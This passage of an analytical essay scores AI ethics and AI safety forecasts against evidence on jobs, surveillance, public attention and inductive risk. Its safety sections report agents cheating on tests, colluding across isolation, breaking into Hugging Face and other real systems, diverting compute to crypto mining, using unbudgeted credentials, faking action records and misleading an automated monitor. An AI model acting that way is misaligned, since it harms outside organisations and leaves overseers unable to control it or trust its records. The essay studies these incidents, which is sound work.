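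Other totals look worse but are harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report in which the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–19 trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5% from the 33.4 million jobs on the trend line. The researchers assumed that the old trend would have continued, and they warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. But white-collar employment has also fallen in absolute terms, by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million.

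Companies' own explanations for job cuts are a poor guide to AI's effect on employment. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that US companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off more than a million people a month. The count may be too high, since companies can use AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway. It also leaves out junior posts that companies decided not to fill.

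### How the employment forecasts did

The studies agree most closely that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but that young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind others their age, mostly because employers hire fewer of them. Researchers still disagree about how large the gap is nationally and how much of it AI caused.

Amodei's forecast is far from coming true. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), 5.6% of new US graduates, a group he expected AI to affect most, were unemployed in early 2026. His longest deadline is still about four years away, and models have become much more capable since most of these data begin. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now. The AI Futures Project's milder forecast for late 2026 did better, although "some jobs" could fit many outcomes.

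The evidence on Acemoglu's 2021 warning is mixed. Later evidence on hiring resembles what his vacancy study found at workplaces exposed to AI. But the later decline in hiring appeared after 2022, so it isn't evidence that the damage was already present in 2021, as he claimed. Economists also suspect that it was caused by a different technology from the AI in his data.

The evidence that jobs have become worse is thinner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between exposed and other occupations, though their data exclude bonuses, overtime and shares. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude. They found no effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023.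 The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and not significant for top earners. This fits Bender and Hanna's argument, but one study that conflicts with payroll records is not enough to confirm it.

Pay is also only part of what makes a job good. In a Danish survey, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or deciding how colleagues should use it. In the same survey, users whose employers encouraged chatbots were more likely to report gains in creativity and job satisfaction, though some people would find checking a machine's work tedious. Wilkins cites a finding by ActivTrak, a workplace analytics company, that people who use AI work 90 minutes a day more than people who don't. AI may add to their work, or busy people may be more likely to use it. None of the employment studies measured how closely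 employers watch their staff, which is a large part of what AI ethics researchers mean by worse work.

### Surveillance and the control of behaviour

Many AI ethics researchers predicted that states, police forces and employers would use AI for surveillance. Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist, made the much stronger prediction that companies would use what they learned about people to control their behaviour.

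The weaker prediction has come true. China's surveillance of the Uyghurs was already well documented in 2021. In London, the Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests following the use of live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces. A low error rate makes wrongful arrests rarer, but it doesn't address the objection to having a camera check every passer-by against a watchlist. Greater accuracy also gives the police more reason to use the system.

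Employers use similar tools widely. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 firms. In the US, 90% of firms used at least one kind of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures include simple programs that few people would call AI, so they are better evidence for the prediction about monitoring than for any prediction about AI in particular.

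Weidinger and colleagues warned about cheaper mass surveillance. Blix and Glimmer mention visas that were revoked after AI tools flagged people's speech, which fits that warning. These cases show that governments want such tools, but not how much money the tools save or how many people officials would have investigated without them.

Zuboff's prediction that technology companies would direct people's behaviour needs different evidence, because a company can know a lot about people without being able to control what they do. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argued that these companies collect data on behaviour, sell predictions based on it, and find that the surest way to make a prediction accurate is to shape what people do. Their goal, she wrote, "is to automate us".

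Two of her main examples are experiments on Facebook users, and both found small effects. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, researchers showed a message about voting to most of a group of 61 million users. They estimated that it produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends, a total equal to about 0.6% of the group. In 2012, researchers hid some cheerful posts from part of a group of 689,003 users. Those users then wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

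Research on targeted advertising has had similar results. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) matched Facebook advertisements to users' personalities, which they inferred from the users' likes. Matched advertisements produced up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones, but very few people bought anything. One campaign, for a beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million users and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. If targeting raises purchases from 10 to 15 in every 100,000 people, sales rise by 50%, but only five more people buy something. Other researchers have pointed out that Facebook's software chose which users saw each advertisement, so some of the difference may not have come from the matching.

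Online political advertising also had little effect on turnout in a large experiment during the 2020 US election. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) worked with a campaign that spent $8.9 million on online advertisements against Donald Trump. The experiment covered two million voters in five closely contested states, and those who received the advertisements saw hundreds on average. Overall turnout did not change, but it rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people likely to support Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 among likely Trump supporters.

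Effects of this size can be worth paying for, and could matter in a very close election, but they are far too small to count as control over people's behaviour. Zuboff was right that companies would try to shape behaviour and would experiment on users without telling them. She greatly overestimated how well these efforts would work, at least with the advertisements and news feeds that researchers have tested. A chatbot that talks to the same person every day may have more influence than an advertisement, so her prediction could prove more accurate in future, but showing that would require new evidence.

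The predictions of surveillance and control had different support from the beginning. Police forces and employers had long watched people, and AI made this easier. The prediction of control relied on companies' claims about their own powers, a fault Vinsel calls criti-hype.

### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

The complaint that extinction warnings distract people from present harm is itself a prediction about cause and effect, though many critics in 2023 stated it as fact. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that prioritizing hypothetical existential harms shifts resources and legislators' attention. But Richards and colleagues described a mechanism, arguing that people and institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it.

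Even if public attention is limited, interest in extinction could displace interest in sport or tax policy rather than concern about biased AI. It could even increase that concern. Alexander made this argument in 2021 in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, which he wrote the day after his reply to Acemoglu. He compared worries to goods in a market. Some are substitutes, so more of one means less of the other, but others are complements and increase together. For example, concern about police violence probably increases concern about police faking evidence. He could think of almost no other cause whose supporters complain about a related cause the way critics of AI safety do.

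Research on long-term AI risk was funded largely by donors who wanted to prevent human extinction. Alexander expected that if these donors gave up on AI, they would turn to pandemics or nuclear war, not to algorithmic bias. This was plausible in 2021, but he offered no data, and his argument has little bearing on governments, which can move money between AI programmes more easily.

Public interest in extinction rose sharply in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and a statement on extinction risk that leading researchers and executives signed in May. This allows a rough test, because if that interest diverted attention, AI ethics organisations should have lost followers, money or influence soon afterwards.

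Funding for AI ethics groups did not fall. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten US foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Prominent AI ethics researchers also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

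The evidence from Google searches is slightly less clear. In data from January 2022 onwards, searches for most AI ethics researchers and organisations did not measurably fall when interest in extinction rose. An increase of one standard deviation in that interest went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, but also with a fall of 0.3 for "copyright" and 0.1 for "AI ethics". These estimates adjust for general interest in AI but assume that nothing else affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely because one news story can discuss both extinction and bias. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI.

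Governments also paid attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and members of the US Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The best evidence that existential risk drew attention away from present harms is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said they chose these subjects because other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. A critic could answer that leaving those problems to others is how attention gets diverted from them.

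### The survey experiments

Comparisons over time can't separate the effect of extinction warnings from everything else that happened in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, addressed this problem with three online survey experiments in 2024, with 3,000 people in the United States, 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were, or how serious they would be.

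In the first survey, the warnings raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Their rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. Participants in the third survey considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

One result pointed towards diversion. In the second survey, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three surveys, and with that many tests, three or four would seem significant by chance even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The third and largest survey found a small, non-significant increase of 0.11 points. That estimate and its *p*-value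 suggest that the true effect in the third survey was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large loss of concern is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

The paper's title is stronger than these results justify. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiment also measured opinions after people read a handful of headlines, whereas critics were worried about years of coverage.

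A deeper limitation of the ratings is that people can raise one without lowering another, which isn't possible when dividing a fixed budget. Suppose people rate their concern about immediate harms at 8 and about existential risk at 5, and a government divides $100 million in the same proportions. Immediate harms receive 8/13 of the money, or about $61.5 million. If extinction warnings raise the second rating to 6 and leave the first unchanged, immediate harms receive 8/14, or about $57.1 million. The survey would show no distraction, even though funding for immediate harms would have fallen by about $4.4 million. That funding would instead rise if the warnings also led the government to increase the total to more than about $107.7 million.

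Whether extinction warnings reduce funding for work on present harms therefore depends on how much they increase total funding, which surveys of public opinion can't measure. The grants of 2023 suggest that the total grew, but they can't show what the foundations would have given if nobody had talked about extinction. The effect on legislation is even harder to study, because a few officials decide which bills reach a vote and public concern is only one of their reasons. Researchers would need to compare similar legislatures or committees that heard different amounts about extinction, and count the hearings, laws and money each devoted to present harms.

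Critics may also have overestimated how much attention extinction attracts. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not mobilised the public for long. They report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, AI safety campaigners who want public support have a practical reason to talk about the harms that AI ethics researchers study.

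## How the predictions of AI safety researchers turned out

Safety researchers who want critics to judge every prediction by one standard have to accept that standard for their own. Three of their predictions are specific enough to score: AI systems would exploit flaws in the goals people gave them, they would deceive the people overseeing them, and capable agents would seek access or resources nobody had assigned to them.

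### What safety researchers predicted

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable systems, whatever their goals, would have reasons to protect themselves, keep their goals from changing and acquire resources. The paperclip-maker of the thought experiment, for example, could make more paperclips if it stayed switched on and had more money and machines. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the argument, which doesn't depend on a system wanting power for its own sake.

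The ideas about exploited goals and deception are also old, but Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* predicted when such behaviour would appear. For 2024, he imagined a company that rewards a chatbot for long conversations and then finds it stalling to prolong them. He expected people to notice such behaviour and correct it easily. He expected no clever deception of humans that year, but thought that by 2025 researchers would contrive tests in which some AI systems lied about how dangerous a proposed design was. He thought the results would shock few people, because other contrived tests would show the opposite.

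One documented case confirms the weak version of these predictions, which is that the behaviour occurs at all. The strong version is that the behaviour is common or continues despite attempts to stop it.

### Cases from tests and from ordinary work

Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour are weak evidence of what a system does in ordinary use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, excludes such tests from its catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 cases come from METR's own tests of ability and two from companies that reported them anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of these 24 happened in real use.

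The catalogue confirms the weak version of two predictions. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR also judged more than 100 solutions to its test tasks to be cheating, which fits the prediction about flawed goals. But no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of its actions.

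METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, so these numbers don't show how often agents misbehave. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, so the catalogue partly reflects which company disclosed the most.

For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have completed them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

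Two research papers describe agents taking resources. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of an agent called ROME, reports that during training the agent diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Money is useful for almost any goal, so this is close to what Omohundro predicted, though the mining is not evidence that ROME planned to spend the money. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a much smaller case. Claude Opus 5 found credentials that the experimenters billed separately from its research budget, checked that using them left the budget unchanged, and made 15 requests costing about six cents. A monitoring agent reported this and the experimenters stopped the run.

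### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious documented incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. The three researchers, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

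OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They ran their own code on its production systems and downloaded private code.

The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have passed without breaking into anything. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

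The incident is strong evidence that agents will exploit flaws in the goals people give them, and will seek access they were not given to do so. The evidence on deception is mixed. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had created. All the false entries the investigators found were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were trying to fool the scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records and could be fooled by the same technique.

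The conclusions have limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, though the investigators said they had noted every important removal. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A rate of misbehaviour is also hard to calculate. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the message board, but over 90% of the 533 agents active there when the attack began soon took part.

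OpenAI's technical report called the agents' actions a "byproduct" of trying to solve the tests. It also described earlier warning signs. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same behaviour, and they decided the test could continue. In early July OpenAI took the compromised system offline, restricted what agents could do and restarted the tests, but agents found a new way to communicate the next day.

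Kokotajlo's expectation that people would easily correct such behaviour therefore looks too optimistic, although he was writing about the weaker systems of 2024. Critics usually accuse safety researchers of the opposite error, being too pessimistic.

### Incidents at Anthropic and in Britain

Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which versions of its model Claude entered real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It also looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address.

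Anthropic first said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers edited the record of Mythos 5's run to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, then let it continue. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing its task and had been reckless about harm.

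The other models that Anthropic studied closely behaved somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that it had no permission. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran that part of the test.

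Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. But Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when researchers removed those claims. An overseer can evidently reach a false conclusion even when nothing is trying to deceive it, so counting only deliberate deception would understate the problem.

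Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. Anthropic's change of mind also matters for the Hugging Face findings, because their conclusions about motive rely heavily on agents' written reasoning too.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), counted 19 instances across 122 attempts at two tests. None of the 19 succeeded, and the institute knew of no harm. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, disabled some safeguards and not told them what they were forbidden to do online. This makes the British case weaker evidence that agents ignore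 limits.

Out-Law also reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to make the developers' products look powerful. That suspicion is reasonable in a field where critics have often repeated companies' claims about themselves, but it fits the Hugging Face case badly, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did, and outside investigators then examined the transcripts.

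### Which steps of the catastrophe argument gained support

Carlsmith's first premise is about AI systems' ability to plan and gain power. The Hugging Face agents planned over several days, divided up the work and broke into a company's production systems. That supports part of his premise, but breaking into computers is only one way to gain power. A few months earlier, METR had found that agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating opponents than at engineering.

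Anthropic's account also supports the premise that safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them without some of the training in appropriate boundaries. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, which it now considers a mistake. But Anthropic's later results give some reason for optimism. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the released model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Training with more of the omitted exercises also reduced biased reasoning.

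The next premise is that deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage. The incidents involved this kind of behaviour on a tiny scale, and most of the agents were in tests with safeguards switched off. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The incidents gave no direct support to the last two premises, that humanity permanently loses power and that this is an existential catastrophe. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

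Omohundro predicted that AI systems would seek power because it helped with other goals, without assuming that they would start with a desire for it. The July agents fit this prediction. They sought access because it helped them try to pass a test, though this was a much smaller aim than taking over. They fit his prediction about self-preservation less well, since some volunteered for experiments that risked their own success, and even ended their own runs, to help other agents cheat.

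A reader who already took the argument seriously should become only somewhat more confident in it. Suppose the reader gives a 50% probability to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build. Suppose also that incidents like these had a 90% chance if the premise is true and a 45% chance if it is false, since badly designed tests would produce some incidents anyway. The probability of the premise then rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.225), or about 67%. If nothing else changes, an overall estimate of 5% rises to about 6.7%.

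Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a much stronger conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with cases from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. There is no agreed scale for this. Her forecast that agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden, unauthorised operation inside an AI company within six months is easier to check, but it runs until early 2027. She also listed what she had got wrong before the investigation, including the number of agents, their cooperation and their attempts to alter records. The general prediction that agents would seek access was too vague for even a specialist to know what to look for.

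### Predictions that failed or came late

Kokotajlo's essay is the best-known success among safety researchers' forecasts. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The share of correct predictions fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

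His technical forecasts were his most accurate. He expected developers to lose interest in model size alone by 2025 and to let models work longer before answering, and he expected useful AI assistants in 2026. Some of his dates were too late. He expected an AI system to first beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that this happened in 2022.

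Kokotajlo did much worse at predicting social effects. He predicted that increasingly powerful AI propaganda would help divide the internet into separate political territories by 2026, and imagined American Christians with their own email service, social network and payment system. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he conceded that he had "basically missed this". He added that he was very unsure how much influence automated accounts have, because the people who run them don't publish their results.

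AI ethics researchers and political scientists had made similar predictions about machine-written text, so this is a failure that the two sides share.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade as the leading companies pulled ahead. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades this prediction as clearly wrong, three others as on track, and four as still open or too early to judge.

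Some people at the leading companies also expected artificial general intelligence too soon. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought it would exist by then.

Cotra, by contrast, underestimated progress in algorithms. In a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform society, she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%, according to a retrospective by Scott Alexander that a reader quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 3.7, while 200% a year multiplies it by 243. Her estimate came mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition task. Safety researchers have therefore erred in both directions rather than consistently exaggerating.

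### The two records side by side

The table lists the main predictions of both communities and their allies. "Observed" means researchers have documented the predicted behaviour or trend, even if its scale is still uncertain. The table gives the mild and extreme versions of a prediction separate verdicts if the evidence for them differs. Adding up the verdicts would not show which community forecasts better, because the total depends on which predictions a reader includes and how broadly each is worded.

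| Prediction | Community | Outcome by December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger language models would use much more energy | AI ethics | Observed | Training runs and data centres use far more electricity |
| This energy use would noticeably harm people in poor countries | AI ethics | Not observed | Little evidence connects such harm to language models |
| Language models would reproduce prejudices in their training data | AI ethics | Observed | Tests found bias in models, with less evidence of harm to people |
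| Rising costs would shut out poorer research groups | AI ethics | Observed | Companies produce nearly all notable models |
| States and employers would use AI for surveillance | AI ethics | Observed | Police forces, governments and firms use such tools |
| Technology companies would control people's behaviour | AI ethics | Not observed | Experiments found only small effects |
| Talk of extinction would divert attention from present harms | AI ethics | Not observed | Funding rose and surveys found no clear loss of concern, though one summit may be an exception |
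| AI would cause large job losses | Both | Partly observed | Young workers in exposed occupations fell behind, but the cause is disputed and mass unemployment has not occurred |
| AI propaganda would wreck democracy or split up the internet | Both | Not observed | Neither has happened, though data on automated accounts are poor |
| AI systems would exploit flaws in their goals | AI safety | Observed | Agents often cheat on tests |
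| AI systems would deceive their overseers | AI safety | Partly observed | Agents misled users and altered test records, but rarely aimed to deceive humans in the largest incident |
| Agents would seek access or resources nobody had assigned | AI safety | Observed | Agents broke into outside systems and diverted computing power |
| Agents would take egregious actions to gain long-term power | AI safety | Not observed | METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in June 2026 |
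| Open-source models would fade | AI safety | Not observed | They remained competitive |
| AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 | AI safety | Not testable so far | The deadline is decades away |

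## Whether higher stakes justify acting on weaker evidence

It will be decades before anyone can check the prediction that AI will disempower humanity by 2070, but governments and companies have to decide before then whether to act on it. They face the same choice, with lower stakes, about hiring tools that may turn out to be biased. Requiring more evidence in one case than in the other is not a double standard if mistakes would do much more harm in one of them.

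### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid weighing the consequences of mistakes. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Scientists should have much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

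The term "inductive risk" comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel and means the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) applies the idea to research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. False positives make dioxins look more dangerous than they are, which leads to excessive regulation and costs industry money, while false negatives make them look safer, which harms public health. A stricter test produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and only a better study can reduce both.

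The consequences of mistakes matter even when scientists are recording data. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxin. Other pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1980 and 1990, and the three evaluations produced different tumour counts. The paper industry had requested the 1990 review, in which seven pathologists settled disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result. Someone deciding whether an AI agent's ambiguous message was a lie, or whether a chatbot's remark was demeaning, must make a similar judgment.

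The dioxin study also shows why failing to observe a harm can be weak evidence of safety. It used 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to 1% of rats that would otherwise have stayed healthy, there would still be about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no extra case among the 50.

Some philosophers object that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others weigh the consequences. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Douglas added that the public can't see many of the choices behind a scientific result, so it can't weigh their consequences.

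Even so, Douglas agreed with Hempel that values are not evidence. The scale of a catastrophe may be a good reason to act on a 3% chance of it, but it doesn't make the catastrophe more likely. Likewise, the injustice of biased hiring doesn't make a particular tool more likely to be biased.

### A decision rule and two examples

A simple rule combines the probability of a harm with the costs of both kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is coming, *L* the loss that acting would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile on average if

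*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

The threshold, *C* / *L*, is the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose an employer is considering a $20,000 audit of its hiring software for bias. If the software is biased, it will cause $500,000 of harm, mostly in lost wages, and the audit would prevent 80% of this, or $400,000. The audit is worth its cost if the probability of bias is at least 20,000 / 400,000, or 5%. The employer should therefore accept up to 19 unnecessary audits for each one that finds a biased program.

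A government is considering a six-month halt to the training of the largest AI models, which would cost $400 billion in delayed products and research. The catastrophe it fears would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If the catastrophe is coming, the halt has a one in ten chance of giving researchers enough time to prevent it, so it would avert an average loss of $10 trillion. The halt is therefore worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is above 4%.

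| Measure | Cost | Loss averted if the harm is coming | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | $20,000 | $400,000 | 5% |
| Same audit, ten times as many applicants | $20,000 | $4 million | 0.5% |
| Six-month halt | $400 billion | $10 trillion | 4% |
| Halt that costs more | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 10% |
| Halt with a one in 100 chance of working | $400 billion | $1 trillion | 40% |

Larger stakes lower the threshold, and more expensive measures raise it. In these examples, the halt costs 20 million times as much as the audit but averts 25 million times as much loss, so their thresholds are similar. Whether a halt requires much stronger evidence than an audit therefore depends on the costs and on how well the halt would work. Carlsmith's first estimate, 5%, would justify the halt in the third row but not those in the last two.

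The rule leaves out the option of gathering more evidence first. Suppose the government thinks the probability of catastrophe is 2%, too low to justify the $400 billion halt. Suppose also that a research programme could establish for certain whether the catastrophe is coming, early enough for a halt to work as well as it would now. The government would then halt training only if the catastrophe was coming, and in that case the halt would save $9.6 trillion after its own cost. The programme would therefore be worth up to 0.02 × $9.6 trillion, or $192 billion. Real research is never that conclusive, but the example shows that evidence too weak to justify a halt can still justify spending a lot on more research.

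### The case for acting early

The AI Futures Project argues that people who are very uncertain whether something is dangerous should not act as if they were certain it was safe. They should act on their best guess, using whatever they have, including expert judgment, risk-benefit analysis and common sense. The group applies this even to dangers decades away, and cites climate change, the US national debt, antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing as problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled. It accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, but still thinks some basic precautions are worthwhile.

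The general principle is sound, but the examples support it less well, because each problem grew out of a trend that people could measure long before the problem became serious. They are therefore better precedents for AI ethics predictions that extend a documented trend than for Carlsmith's prediction. The list also leaves out forgotten warnings about harms that never happened. Rejecting the assumption of safety doesn't justify assuming danger, so anyone who wants an expensive measure still has to argue that the probability exceeds the threshold.

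Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for more evidence can be a way to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues put these statements next to a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, partly because of its emphasis on "hypothetical risks". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, noticed a sudden increase that year in calls for "evidence-based policy", many of them from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

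The comparison with tobacco shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that Lofgren or Newsom did so. Scientists already had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking caused cancer, whereas nobody had observed an AI catastrophe by 2024. The early research on the ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a closer parallel. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and their prediction led others to look for it.

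Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is skewed because some harms, such as overt bias, are much easier to observe than others. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, but the company never published a report explaining why. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and this record made engineers less attentive to warnings.

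These arguments apply to predictions of social harm as much as to predictions of catastrophe. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre, who opposed action against AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of it. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* likewise reports that people counter warnings about both discrimination and biological weapons by claiming there is insufficient proof.

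However, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims for such rules, including registering the most advanced models, assessing risks independently, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents.

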